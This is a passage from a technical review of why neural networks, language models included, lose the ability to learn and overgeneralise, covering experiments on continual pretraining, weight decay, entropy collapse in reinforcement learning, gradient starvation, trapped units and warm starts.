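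The decline also occurred without abrupt changes of language. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained their three smallest models on a constant mixture of all eight languages, and all three eventually became worse at learning Vietnamese. The 27-million-weight model declined more slowly than when the languages alternated, falling below its first result after 475 billion tokens rather than 320 billion. Abrupt changes may therefore speed up the decline.

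A falling learning rate can't be the cause either, because the researchers kept the rate constant apart from a short warm-up at the start of each language. They also reset the optimiser each time, so the problem lay in the weights and not in outdated records of past gradients.

### What changed inside the models

None of the internal measurements consistently tracked the decline. In the 106-million-weight model, the average size of the weights fell for 12 cycles after the model had begun to get worse. In the 53-million-weight model, the weights grew while learning was still improving.

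Dormant units, counted with Sokar and colleagues' formula, were no better an indicator of plasticity loss. They made up more than 95% of one layer in the 53-million-weight model and almost 80% of one layer in the 106-million-weight model. But their share stopped rising after the fifth cycle in the 12-million-weight model, which lost more plasticity than either of the others.

The researchers also examined attention heads, the parts of a language model that select which earlier tokens to use. Some heads spread their attention almost evenly over the text, while others focused on very few tokens. In some models, all the heads in a layer did one or the other, and one such layer later recovered. The share of heads that focused on very few tokens rose in the 53-million-weight model but fell in the 106-million-weight one. An engineer therefore has to train a copy of a model to find out whether it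 can still learn.

### Extrapolating to larger models

Larger models began to decline later. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues fitted a curve to the turning points:

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269

P is the number of weights, again without the token table, and T is the number of 5-billion-token tasks after which learning starts to get worse. For a model with one billion weights, P^0.8269 is about 27.7 million. Multiplying by 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ gives 360 tasks, or 1.8 trillion tokens. For seven billion weights, the result is about 1,800 tasks, or 9 trillion tokens.

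Because the exponent is less than one, doubling a model's size delays the decline by a factor of only 1.77. The predicted limit is 1,800 tokens per weight for the model with one billion weights and about 1,300 for the model with seven billion. A developer who increases training data in proportion to model size will therefore eventually reach the limit.

Both predictions are extrapolations, the first to a model three times the size of the largest one tested and the second to a model 22 times that size. The curve was fitted to only eight turning points, and it fits the 12- and 53-million-weight models poorly. It fitted better than the three other types of curve the researchers tried, but that is little evidence that it holds for models far outside the tested range.

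Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues note that their predictions agree with the earlier overtraining results, in which OLMo-1B got worse at around 2.5 trillion tokens and the larger models showed no effect. The agreement is encouraging but weak, because any curve that put the limit for seven billion weights above 3 trillion tokens would fit the result for the larger models equally well. The studies also measured different things, since part of OLMo-1B's decline was forgetting.

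If the curve held at larger sizes, a model as big as Llama-3-8B would pass its turning point at around 10 trillion tokens, and Meta used 15 trillion. This might not matter in practice, because the formula predicts when learning starts to get worse but not how much worse it gets. A model just past its best point may still learn better than it did early in training.

### Weight decay in pretraining

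Developers usually choose pretraining settings to get the lowest loss at the end of pretraining. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, found that this can produce a model that does worse after fine-tuning.

The experiments varied only the strength of weight decay, λ, in models of two designs, Llama-2 and OLMo-2. At each training step, weight decay shrinks every weight by a fraction equal to λ times the learning rate. The usual value of λ is 0.1, which at the OLMo-2 learning rate of 0.0004 removes 0.004% of each weight per step. The models were pretrained, then fine-tuned on tasks that included six sets of reasoning problems in mathematics, medicine and other subjects.

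| Model | Pretraining tokens per weight | Best λ for pretraining loss | Best λ for reasoning after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion weights | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In four of the five cases, the value that worked best after fine-tuning was higher than the value that gave the lowest pretraining loss. The exception was the largest Llama-2 model, which is the least informative case because Han and colleagues tried only three values for it.

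The conflict is clearest in the last row, where the longer-trained OLMo-2 model finished pretraining with losses of 2.6088, 2.6208 and 2.7064 at weight decays (λ) of 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0. The two models with the higher losses did noticeably better at reasoning after fine-tuning. But on general tests taken before fine-tuning, the three scored 61%, 60% and 56%, so the strongest weight decay lowered general performance.

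Han and colleagues also tested whether the benefit of higher weight decay in pretraining depended on the fine-tuning settings. They fine-tuned OLMo-2 models on two of the reasoning datasets with 27 combinations of learning rate, batch size and weight decay, producing 216 fine-tuned models in all. Across these settings, models pretrained with higher weight decay still tended to do better.

The experiment shows that weight decay affects how well a model does after further training, but it does not show that plasticity declines as pretraining goes on. Han and colleagues also measured plasticity by the final score on the new task, which depends on both what the model already knew and how much it learned.

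They are less certain why weight decay helps. Models trained with stronger weight decay overfitted their pretraining data less, and simple classifiers could predict a text's topic or mood more accurately from the models' internal activity. Their attention matrices also had a lower rank. In Dohare and colleagues' image networks, learning had worsened as rank fell, but that was the rank of a layer's outputs, not of its weights.

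Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues used the standard weight decay of 0.1 throughout, so a stronger setting might have delayed the decline they saw. It is unknown whether stronger weight decay would help the largest models. Han and colleagues suggest that for very large or very heavily trained models, a lower pretraining loss may matter more than extra plasticity. In *Training Language Models That Can Continue to Learn* (2026), an article about the same work, they ask whether the benefit also extends to models that undergo extensive reinforcement learning.

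### Loss of variety in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can stop improving a language model for another reason. A common method for teaching models to reason has the model write several answers to each problem, then makes the better ones more likely. It gives answer i the score

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where rᵢ is the answer's reward and the mean and standard deviation cover all the answers to that problem. If four of eight answers are right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the right answers score +1 and the wrong ones −1. If all eight are the same, their rewards are equal, every difference from the mean is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

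The variety of a model's answers limits what it can learn. Researchers measure this variety by entropy, the average of −log p over the tokens the model generates, where p is the probability it gave each token. If a model gives two possible next words a 50% chance each, the entropy for that word is 0.69. If it gives one a 99% chance and the other 1%, the entropy is 0.06.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 open models, with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, on mathematics and programming problems without trying to preserve entropy. In every run, entropy fell steeply at the start and then declined towards zero, while scores rose and levelled off. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the improvement in scores came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps.

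A simple formula fitted the relation between the score R and the entropy H:

R = −a·exp(H) + b

The constants a and b depend on the model and its training data. If a were 0.2 and b were 0.7, for instance, the model would score 37% at an entropy of 0.5, 48% at 0.1, and its maximum of 50% at zero. Cui and colleagues fitted the formula to the first 36 steps of training for one family of models and predicted their scores over the next 200 steps, with a typical error of about one percentage point.

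Entropy falls because the answers that earn rewards are usually ones the model already favours. For a simplified model that stores a separate score for each answer, Cui and colleagues show that one training step changes entropy by approximately

ΔH ≈ −η · Cov(log π(a), π(a)A(a))

where η is the learning rate, π(a) is the probability of answer a, and A(a) is how far its reward exceeds the average. Suppose a model gives one answer with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.2. If the likely answer is right, the covariance is about 0.07 and entropy falls. If the unlikely answer is right, the covariance is about −0.07 and entropy rises. When Cui and colleagues measured both sides of the formula in a seven-billion-weight model, they moved closely together, and the covariance stayed positive throughout.

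This simplified model updates its scores by the same rule as Barzdukas and colleagues' model of Alice and Bob, but it scores single answers instead of whole characters.

A fall in entropy is not strictly a loss of plasticity, because a model whose answers are all alike might still learn well from answers from another source. Nikishin and colleagues' game-playing agents had a similar problem in that their training data depended on their own behaviour, but their networks failed to learn even from good data.

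The formula also does not hold everywhere. Cui and colleagues caution that studies using other models or training data found different patterns. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that scores can keep rising without a loss of entropy, and that the relation between the two depends heavily on the task. It also reports that models whose entropy collapsed further had less accurate confidence in their answers.

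Experiments that prevent entropy from collapsing give better evidence that the collapse is harmful. Cui and colleagues limited the updates from the tokens that reduce entropy most. According to verl's *Recipe*, the documentation for a software version of their method, this raised the average score of a 32-billion-parameter model from 45.8% to 52.2%. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that low entropy throughout training led to lower scores, while a drop in the last few steps made little difference. Its methods for preserving entropy also left models better able to train on a further task, which connects entropy collapse to the broader loss of plasticity.

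### Longer training with resets

Nvidia's report *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a model with 1.5 billion weights that kept improving through a much longer course of reinforcement learning. The researchers trained it on 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic and instruction-following. They encouraged variety in its answers and slightly penalised it for moving too far from a reference copy of the model.

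The penalty helped to preserve entropy, but it grew as the model moved away from the reference and eventually held back learning. The researchers therefore periodically replaced the reference with a recent copy of the model and reset the optimiser. After one reset, the model recovered from a sharp drop in its programming scores. By the end, its average scores had risen by 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in programming and 54.8% on logic puzzles.

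These resets left the model's own weights unchanged, unlike the resets that Nikishin and colleagues used on game-playing agents. If learning resumed from the same weights, those weights could still be trained, and the obstacle was probably the penalty or the optimiser. But the researchers also added data, changed the rewards and increased the number of answers per problem between stages, so the whole improvement can't be attributed to the resets.

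Other evidence on resets is mixed. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that replacing the reference worked better than gradually weakening the penalty. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) notes that some successful methods for training reasoning models leave out the penalty, and so have no reference to reset.

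### Whether scale makes the problem minor

After pretraining, a current language model may go through further training on selected text, then training to imitate good answers, then reinforcement learning with several kinds of reward. The 2026 essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that this sequence could not work if language models suffered badly from forgetting or loss of plasticity.

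According to the essay, scale and pretraining do the most to limit forgetting and loss of plasticity. In a wider network, different tasks tend to change different weights, so they interfere less. Pretrained networks also forget less than networks trained from scratch, and this advantage grows with model size. Normalisation layers and weight decay help to preserve plasticity, and developers often make the transitions between training stages less abrupt. The essay's author considers it a more serious weakness that models draw too little on earlier learning when they meet a new field. A mathematician who knows hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster, but language models don't reliably do so.

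The success of these stages is good evidence that loss of plasticity is not severe in current models. It doesn't rule out a smaller loss, because a model can learn well enough to be useful and still learn less than it could have. For example, Han and colleagues' models all learned their new tasks, but the usual weight decay gave worse results than a higher value. Much of the essay's evidence about scale also concerns forgetting rather than plasticity.

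Normalisation layers and weight decay did not prevent the decline in Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues' models, which leaves size as the main difference between those models and commercial ones. Their results support the essay on size, since the larger models declined later and less. The paper and the essay disagree about whether size can solve the problem permanently, and no experiment has yet followed a very large model through hundreds of successive tasks.

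Both sides can accept that large models still learn well after a handful of training stages, that the declines measured so far are small, and that greater size delays these declines but has not been shown to prevent them. The essay itself acknowledges that the problem has not disappeared. How much it matters depends on how long developers keep training the same weights. A company that starts each new model from random weights may never reach the point of decline, but one that updates a single model for many years could.

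## Mathematical explanations of both failures

Experiments can show that a network has overgeneralised or become slower to learn, but they often don't show why. Researchers have proved how both failures can arise in simplified networks.

### Two clues that always agree

Suppose a classifier has to predict a label y, which is either +1 or −1, from two numbers. In every training example the inputs are (3y, y), so both numbers have the same sign as the label, but one is three times as large as the other. A linear classifier computes the score

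s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

and predicts +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. Training starts with both weights at zero and minimises the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−ys)), which is close to zero when the score is large and has the right sign.

A gradient step on one example changes the weights by

Δw = ηpy(3y, y) = ηp(3, 1)

where η is the learning rate and p is the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong label. The label drops out because y² = 1. Every step therefore points along (3, 1), and training ends with the weights at c(3, 1) for some positive number c.

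On the training examples, the score is c(9y + y) = 10cy. If the inputs disagree, as in (3y, −y), the score is c(9y − y) = 8cy. The classifier still predicts the sign of the larger input, with a score 80% as large. If the smaller input determined the true label, this prediction is wrong, but with c = 0.5 the classifier's confidence drops only from 99.3% to 98.2%.

The training data are also consistent with a different result. The weights (0, 5) give every training example the same score as (1.5, 0.5), but with them the smaller input determines the prediction when the two inputs disagree. The two sets of weights differ only along the direction (1, −3), and changing the weights in that direction does not affect the score of any training example.

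Training never changes the weights along that direction either, so they keep their initial component along it. Suppose the weights start at (−1, 3), which also gives every training example a score of zero. Training again adds (1.5, 0.5), and the weights end at (0.5, 3.5). The training scores are the same as before, but the score for (3, −1) is now −2 instead of 4, so the two classifiers give opposite answers for that input.

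Similarly, Brown and Young's maze agents kept their preference for diamonds because training on a red cross did not affect it. Barzdukas and colleagues' equations for a mixture of policies also do not determine behaviour outside the training tasks. In all these cases, the behaviour that the data do not determine depends on the starting weights and the training method.

### How a strong feature suppresses a weak one

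In the example above, the smaller input adds nothing during training. But a strong feature can also limit how much the classifier learns from a weaker one that would have helped with some examples. The size of each step depends on p, the probability the classifier assigns to the wrong label. p starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.0067 once the score reaches 5, which makes the steps about 75 times smaller. By then the classifier relies mostly on the larger input, and little gradient is left for learning anything else.

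Weight decay gives training a definite end point, which makes the effect easy to calculate. With a penalty of 0.005(w₁² + w₂²) added to the loss, the weight on the smaller input settles at about 3.4 if that input is the only one available, and at about 0.5 if the larger input is available too.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for a case in which frequent features slow the learning of rare ones. Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, gave a more general definition. Feature i starves feature j if

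dzⱼ\*/d(sᵢ²) < 0

where sᵢ is the strength of feature i in the training data, and zⱼ\* is how strongly the trained network responds to feature j. In other words, making one feature stronger leaves the network less responsive to the other.

Pezeshki and colleagues prove that this happens under fairly narrow conditions. The network must be so wide that its output changes almost linearly with its weights. It must be trained on two classes with cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, which is called the logistic loss when there are two classes. The data must contain two features of unequal strength, each occurring mostly in its own examples but slightly in the other's. These features are mathematical directions that need not match anything a person would name, such as a colour or a shape.

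The researchers tested experimentally whether the effect extends beyond these conditions. In one experiment, they trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two crescent-shaped groups of points. The network learned a curved boundary when the groups required one. When the researchers shifted the groups slightly so that a straight line could just separate them, the network ignored the points' vertical position and drew a boundary very close to them. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and Adam made no difference.

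Another experiment used handwritten digits coloured red or green. The network had to tell low digits from high ones, but a quarter of the labels were wrong, so a network using only shape could be at most 75% accurate. Colour matched the label in 80% to 90% of training images and only 10% of test images. Ordinary training gave 91.1% accuracy on the training images and 23.7% on the test images, far below the 50% expected from guessing.

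Pezeshki and colleagues then penalised large outputs instead of large weights, to keep the network from becoming so confident from colour alone. Test accuracy rose to 68.4%. The network scored 9.4% on images that contained only colour, the same as the ordinary network, which shows that it had still learned the colour rule. But it was less confident in that rule, so the digit's shape could change its answer. This supports the proposed mechanism, although the researchers chose their settings with access to the test images.

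The output penalty would not help the two-input classifier, because the penalty's gradient also points along (3, 1). The training images of coloured digits included some in which colour and label disagreed, and the penalty helped the network learn from them.

Average accuracy can hide the same problem in ordinary photographs. Blond men made up 0.85% of the training images in a collection of celebrity portraits. A network trained to tell blond from dark hair was right 94.6% of the time on average but only 40.4% for blond men, because it had associated blond hair with women.

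Gradient starvation can produce shortcuts, which *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under harder conditions. But if the strong feature remains reliable after training, ignoring weak ones can protect a network from overfitting. Whether a learned rule is a sensible simplification or a shortcut therefore depends on where the network is later used.

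### What an agent must learn to handle many shifts

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) asked what an agent must have learned if it copes with many distribution shifts without retraining. They concluded that it must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment, meaning a record of which variables affect which others, and with what probabilities.

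They treat a shift as an intervention, such as forcing a variable to a particular value or moving it by a fixed amount. A mixture of interventions applies one of several at random, with known probabilities. Suppose that, under every such mixture σ, the agent's policy π satisfies

E[U | π, σ] ≥ E[U | best policy, σ] − δ

where U is the agent's reward and δ is its largest regret. Then an observer can use the agent's choices to reconstruct a causal model. Every probability in this model is within some margin of the true value. The margin is zero when δ is zero and grows in proportion to δ when δ is small.

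The proof relies on finding the points at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose the courier agent can send orders over a bridge or by ferry. Ferry orders have a 60% chance of arriving on time, and bridge orders arrive on time unless there is a traffic jam. The bridge is the better choice when the chance of a jam is below 40%.

An observer can find r, the chance that rain causes a jam, by setting up a series of shifts with different values of p. In each shift, a jam is guaranteed with probability p, and otherwise it rains, so the chance of a jam is p + (1 − p)r. Suppose the agent switches to the ferry when this chance reaches 0.4, and the observer sees it switch at p = 0.2. Then 0.2 + 0.8r = 0.4, so r is 0.25. The observer has learned how rain affects traffic from the agent's choices, without measuring traffic. If the agent's regret can be as high as 0.02, it may switch when the chance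 of a jam is between 0.38 and 0.42, so r could be between 0.225 and 0.275.

The theorem requires that:

- the agent's decision does not influence the parts of the environment that affect its reward, which covers classification and prediction but not walking through a maze;
- at least one shift changes the best decision;
- the agent has low regret under all mixtures of interventions on all the variables;
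- the environment is not one of a few finely balanced exceptions, for instance where a variable changes how widely outcomes vary but not their average.

The agent also knows which shift has occurred. This makes the theorem stronger, because an agent that copes without this information would also cope if given it.

Later work relaxes some of these conditions. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the result in 2025 to sequences of decisions that affect the environment. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves a related result for agents that pursue many goals, and also proves that an agent concerned only with immediate results can be optimal without learning how the environment responds to its actions.

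An agent that has learned only to pick the nearest courier therefore cannot do well under every shift. But the theorem does not identify which shift the agent will fail under. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) also objects that few real agents come close to meeting the theorem's condition of low regret everywhere. A single poorly learned part of the environment can invalidate a worst-case guarantee, even if that part is irrelevant to most of what the agent does.

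The theorem also does not show that training will produce a causal model. Medical records may show how often each disease occurs with each symptom, but the same frequencies could arise whether diseases cause symptoms or symptoms cause diseases. After some shifts, the correct predictions depend on which is true. Without other kinds of data or further assumptions, no training method can guarantee good predictions in both cases, however many such records it uses.

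Here, "learning a causal model" means only that the agent's policy contains enough information for an observer to reconstruct the model. The network need not store the model separately or consult it when making decisions.

### Silent units and identical units

Loss of plasticity needs a different kind of explanation, because the question is why further training fails to change a network. The simplest obstacles involve individual units. Many networks use ReLU units, which add up their weighted inputs to get z = Σ wⱼxⱼ + b and then output h = max(0, z). The gradient for an incoming weight is

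∂L/∂wⱼ = (∂L/∂h) · f′(z) · xⱼ

where f′(z) is 1 if z is positive and 0 if it is negative. If z is negative for every input, all these gradients are zero. For example, a unit with weights of 1 and 1 and a bias b of −5 is silent whenever both inputs lie between 0 and 1, because z is then at most −3. The gradients for the unit's outgoing weights are zero too, since each is proportional to the unit's output. No amount of training on such inputs will change the unit.

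Weight decay does not revive a dead unit, because shrinking the weights and the bias by the same fraction brings z closer to zero but leaves it negative. This may be why dead units kept accumulating when Dohare and colleagues added weight decay.

Training can also get stuck when two active units are identical. If they have the same incoming weights and the same outgoing weights, they give the same output on every input and receive the same error signal from the next layer. Their gradients are therefore equal, so they remain identical after every training step. Together they compute only what a single unit with twice the outgoing weights could.

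A network with two ReLU units can represent the function |x| exactly, as max(0, x) + max(0, −x). If the units start as copies of each other, both end up active on the same side of zero, and the network can never learn |x|. By Rosseau and colleagues' definition, this network has lost plasticity but not expressivity, because weights that represent |x| exactly still exist but training can't reach them.

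Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2025) built a general theory on these two cases in *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World*. They define a trapping region as a set of weight settings where the gradient never points out of the set, and they prove that silent units and duplicated units both create such regions. Both regions are flat, so ordinary training steps can't leave them, whereas a step of finite size might overshoot the edge of a curved region. The trap created by duplicates does not depend on the data, so it persists when the task changes.

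Their theorem covers more than exact copies. Suppose units A₁ and A₂ in one layer give the same output h, and feed units B₁ and B₂ in the next layer through these weights:

| | To B₁ | To B₂ |
|---|---|---|
| From A₁ | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| From A₂ | 0.3 | 0.7 |

B₁ and B₂ are also duplicates, although the network looks varied, because each receives a total of h. If they also receive the same error signal, all four weights have the same gradient and change by the same amount, so the totals stay equal.

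The theorem about silent units assumes that they stay silent on all later inputs, but in a deeper layer, changes in earlier layers may reactivate them. The theorem about duplicates requires the totals to match exactly. Joudaki and colleagues tested it by widening trained networks with copied units and training them further. The copies stayed together under ordinary gradient descent and Adam. The researchers suggest that weight decay may help by breaking some of these symmetries, but ordinary weight decay would not separate two exact copies because it shrinks both by the same fraction.

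Random noise does separate them. In simple networks, one step with noise 1% the size of the gradient was enough to start moving the network out of the region where gradient descent gets stuck. Vision transformers, a newer type of image network, also left this region after a small disturbance but did not move far from it. A region that gradient descent can't leave may therefore be easy to leave by other means. The theory does not yet predict how much noise a given network needs.

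### Steps that shrink as weights grow

A network with normalisation layers can learn more slowly because its steps have become too small, even if it has no silent or duplicated units. Multiplying all the weights before such a layer by ten leaves the output unchanged, because the layer's rescaling cancels the multiplication. The output therefore depends on the direction of the weight vector, not its length.

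Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Normalization and effective learning rates in reinforcement learning*, describe how this affects learning. If the weight vector becomes c times longer, two things happen under plain gradient descent:

1. The gradient becomes c times smaller, because a given change in the weights now turns the vector less and so affects the output less.
2. A step of any given size turns the vector by a c times smaller angle.

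The two effects multiply, so the effective step size is

η̃ = η/‖w‖²

where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. With a learning rate of 0.1, the effective step is 0.1 when the length is 1. If the length grows tenfold, the effective step falls a hundredfold, to 0.001. Adam largely cancels changes in the size of the gradient, which leaves only the effect on the angle. Its effective step is η/‖w‖, so it falls tenfold.

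If the length of a layer's weight vector does not affect the layer's output, plain gradient descent can only make the vector longer. The gradient has no component along the vector, so each step is at right angles to it and, by Pythagoras' theorem, adds the square of the step's length to the square of the vector's length. As the vector grows, the effective step size keeps falling unless training includes weight decay or someone raises the learning rate.

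To test the explanation, Lyle and colleagues trained a small image network on random labels and replaced the labels 500 times. The weights grew and performance declined. When they scaled the weights back to their original length after each task, the network kept learning as well as a fresh one. Rescaling did not change the network's answers, so this result is unusually clear evidence that the weights' length had caused the decline. But the formula is exact only where normalisation fully cancels the length, and random labels are an artificial task.

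Shrinking steps can also be useful when a model trains on a single task. They act like a falling learning rate, and Lyle and colleagues found that some game-playing agents depend on this to learn fine details. The decline becomes harmful when the task changes after the steps have become tiny.

Normalisation also weakens the argument about silent units. If it comes before the ReLU, each unit's input affects how the layer rescales the others, so a silent unit still receives a small gradient through the active ones. Adam can enlarge that gradient enough to reactivate the unit. Normalisation therefore removes one obstacle to learning but creates another. Springer and colleagues' language models showed the opposite change, progressive sensitivity, in which the same amount of noise did more damage the longer the models had been trained.

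### Too few directions for fast learning

Even with steps of a reasonable size, training can be slow if few changes to the weights would reduce the loss. In *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Prakash, He and colleagues (2025) explain this through curvature, which is how sharply the loss bends when the weights move in a given direction. The eigenvalues of a matrix called the Hessian give the curvature along each of a set of independent directions.

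To see how curvature limits learning, Prakash and colleagues analysed a simplified network in which the error on a new task splits into independent components. After K training steps, the share of a component that remains is

(1 − ηλ)^K

where λ is the eigenvalue for that component. With a learning rate of 0.01 and 1,000 steps, a component with an eigenvalue of 1 falls to about 0.004% of its original size. A component with an eigenvalue of 0.001 keeps 99% of its size.

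A fixed training budget therefore divides the directions into fast and slow ones. If "slow" means that more than half the error remains after 1,000 steps, every eigenvalue below about 0.07 is slow in this example. An initial error of 4 in the slow directions would leave an error of at least 2. Training can succeed only if the slow directions start with little error, or if the engineer accepts a large final error. Changing the task gradually can help, because the old weights then start with a small error. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* similarly argues that the old weights stay near the new minimum when the task changes gradually.

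Prakash and colleagues call the loss of fast directions "spectral collapse". A network they trained on Continual ImageNet with standard methods had many directions with usable curvature at the start of task 50, but only a few by task 300. More curvature at the start of a task was associated with higher accuracy at the end of it. Methods that preserved the ability to learn, including some designed for other purposes, also preserved curvature.

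The researchers also prove that shuffling the pixels of an image does not change the learning directions of an infinitely wide network of the simplified kind. A newly initialised network should therefore learn each shuffled version of the digits equally easily. The difficulty must then come from the weights left by earlier tasks, as Dohare and colleagues' experiments had suggested.

The proof of the condition for learning assumes that only the first layer's weights change, each ReLU unit stays on or off for a given input, and the loss is the squared error. Under those assumptions the fast directions never disappear, because the matrix that determines them stays fixed. The mathematics therefore explains why a network learns badly once it has lost them, but not why it loses them. Prakash and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for the causal claim is empirical and that they have no results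 for language models. The methods that kept curvature high also changed the weights in other ways, so the comparisons do not isolate curvature as the cause.

### Representations that shrink or stretch too much

*The Dual Nature of Plasticity Loss in Deep Continual Learning* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) gives one explanation for why a network can fail to fit new data and another for why it can fit the data but do badly on fresh examples. Slow reduction of the training error cannot explain the second failure.

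The finite-time Lyapunov exponent measures how small differences between inputs change on the way to a network's internal representation. It is negative if the differences shrink and positive if they grow. Training on a classification task tends to produce both effects, drawing examples of the same class together and pushing different classes apart.

Over many tasks, these changes accumulate. If inputs from a new task fall in a region where the network has removed almost all differences, it can't tell them apart, and accuracy falls on both training and test examples. If the inputs fall in an over-stretched region, tiny differences between them have large and erratic effects. The network can then fit almost any training set, but what it learns from one example applies poorly to similar ones, so only test accuracy falls.

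Wang and colleagues' theory predicts that shrinking is more likely when the representation has few dimensions and stretching when it has many. Their experiments with small networks supported this prediction. On Continual ImageNet, both problems occurred and could affect the same network at once. A single measure of the network's health, such as how varied its activity is, could therefore improve as one problem eases, even though the other is getting worse.

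### Compression as a possible link

The processes that cause overgeneralisation and loss of plasticity may overlap. A network generalises partly by discarding details that don't matter for its task. Late in training, a classifier often gives all examples of a class almost the same internal representation, which is called neural collapse. Joudaki and colleagues argue that this compression helps when the data doesn't change, but also leads the network towards duplicated units.

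Suppose a hidden layer in the two-input classifier passes on only 3x₁ + x₂, which is enough for the original task. This sum is zero for both (1, −3) and (−1, 3), so later layers can't tell them apart. Further training can change the combination, but if all the layer's units are copies of one another, they change together and the layer never passes on two separate numbers. The network therefore can't learn a new task that sorts inputs into four groups by the signs of x₁ and x₂.

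The layer has discarded the direction (1, −3), which also determines what happens when the two inputs disagree. This loss of information can therefore both make the classifier follow the wrong input and deprive it of something it needs for later learning.

Joudaki and colleagues support the link with a theorem about correlations between units. It uses the quantity

Ψ = Σ Cᵢⱼ²(1 − Cᵢⱼ²)

where Cᵢⱼ is the correlation between units i and j, and the sum covers all pairs of different units. A pair with a correlation of 0.7 contributes about 0.25 each time it is counted, while a pair with a correlation of 0, 1 or −1 contributes nothing. The theorem shows that a nonlinear layer increases the variety of its signals as long as Ψ is above zero. If that variety has stopped increasing, every pair of units must be either uncorrelated or perfectly correlated, and perfectly correlated units are close to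 being duplicates.

The theorem assumes that the signals entering the layer follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. It describes a state in which variety could settle, but does not prove that training will reach it. In experiments on 40 image tasks with four types of network, dead or duplicated units became more common as training accuracy fell. This is consistent with the argument but does not show which change came first.

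Other evidence suggests the link is only partial. *Can We Understand Plasticity Through Neural Collapse?* (2024) found a strong correlation between neural collapse and loss of plasticity when a network overfitted its first task, but the correlation weakened as training on that task went on. In continual learning, networks that had lost plasticity no longer showed neural collapse. A network can't form neat clusters for a task it can't fit, so compression might reduce plasticity earlier and then disappear, though the study does not settle whether this happens.

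The two failures can also occur separately. The version of GPT-4o trained on insecure code overgeneralised but could still learn. A network trained on random labels can lose plasticity even though the labels contain no general rule for it to overgeneralise.

### Why no single cause covers every case

Some of these theories disagree about what goes wrong. Joudaki and colleagues attribute the problem to feature learning, in which a network substantially reorganises its internal representation. They argue that a network whose weights stay near their random starting point avoids the traps. Prakash and colleagues' proof uses a simplified network of this kind, with a fixed set of learning directions. In *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, Lyle and colleagues attribute the problem to too little feature learning, because a network may fit new data with its old features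 instead of replacing them.

These accounts are compatible if the problems occur at different times. A network might reorganise itself thoroughly for an early task, and later lack the effective step size or learning directions to do so again. Lyle and colleagues' finding that a larger effective step restored feature learning fits that sequence. But there are still competing explanations for poor test accuracy after successful training. Lyle and colleagues attribute it to old features that the network fails to overwrite, while Wang, Dai and colleagues attribute it to representations that have become too sensitive.

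*Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* disproves the simplest unified theory, that a network with a sufficiently varied representation can always learn. Wang and colleagues construct a network that represents almost all its inputs distinctly but can't improve at its task. With 100 inputs, for example, 98 have separate representations and a correct answer of zero. The other two produce no activity and have non-zero correct answers. All the output weights start at zero, so the network already answers the 98 correctly and receives no gradient from the other two.

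The network's effective rank is 98, but its error never falls. A sufficiently wide random network would, with high probability, remove almost all the error in one step. Wang and colleagues designed the case to be extreme and do not suggest that ordinary training produces it. The case is consistent with Prakash and colleagues' condition, which depends on both the number of fast directions and whether the error lies in them, and a measurement that ignores the correct answers can't determine where the error lies.

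No single explanation fits real language models well. In Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues' experiments, neither growing weights nor dormant units consistently correlated with the decline, though either may still be a cause in other networks.

Engineers can use the mathematics to test for individual causes. In a fully normalised network, an engineer can shorten the weight vectors without changing the outputs. If learning then recovers, the weight updates had become too small. If it recovers only after the engineer adds a little random noise, duplicated units are a more likely cause. If neither helps, the network may have lost curvature, or its representation may have shrunk or stretched too far for the new data.

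## Trials of methods that keep a network able to learn

Shrinking a network's weights and adding noise can help restore its ability to learn, as well as show why it lost that ability. Ash and Adams (2019) combined the two in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* for networks that regularly receive new data. Later methods reset only the least useful parts of a network, keep its weights near safe values, or raise the learning rate when the data change.

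### The cost of a warm start

A company that collects data every day should save time by starting each round of training from the previous weights (a warm start), since most of the data are the same as before. To see how warm starts affect accuracy, Ash and Adams trained image classifiers on half of a dataset, then on all of it, and compared them with classifiers trained on all of it from random weights. The table gives the accuracy of both sets of classifiers on held-out images after training with the Adam optimiser.

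| Dataset | Type of model | Random start | Warm start |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, ten classes) | 18-layer residual network | 78.0% | 74.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 18-layer residual network | 41.4% | 35.0% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 18-layer residual network | 93.6% | 93.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Three-layer network | 39.4% | 36.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Logistic regression | 33.8% | 33.3% |

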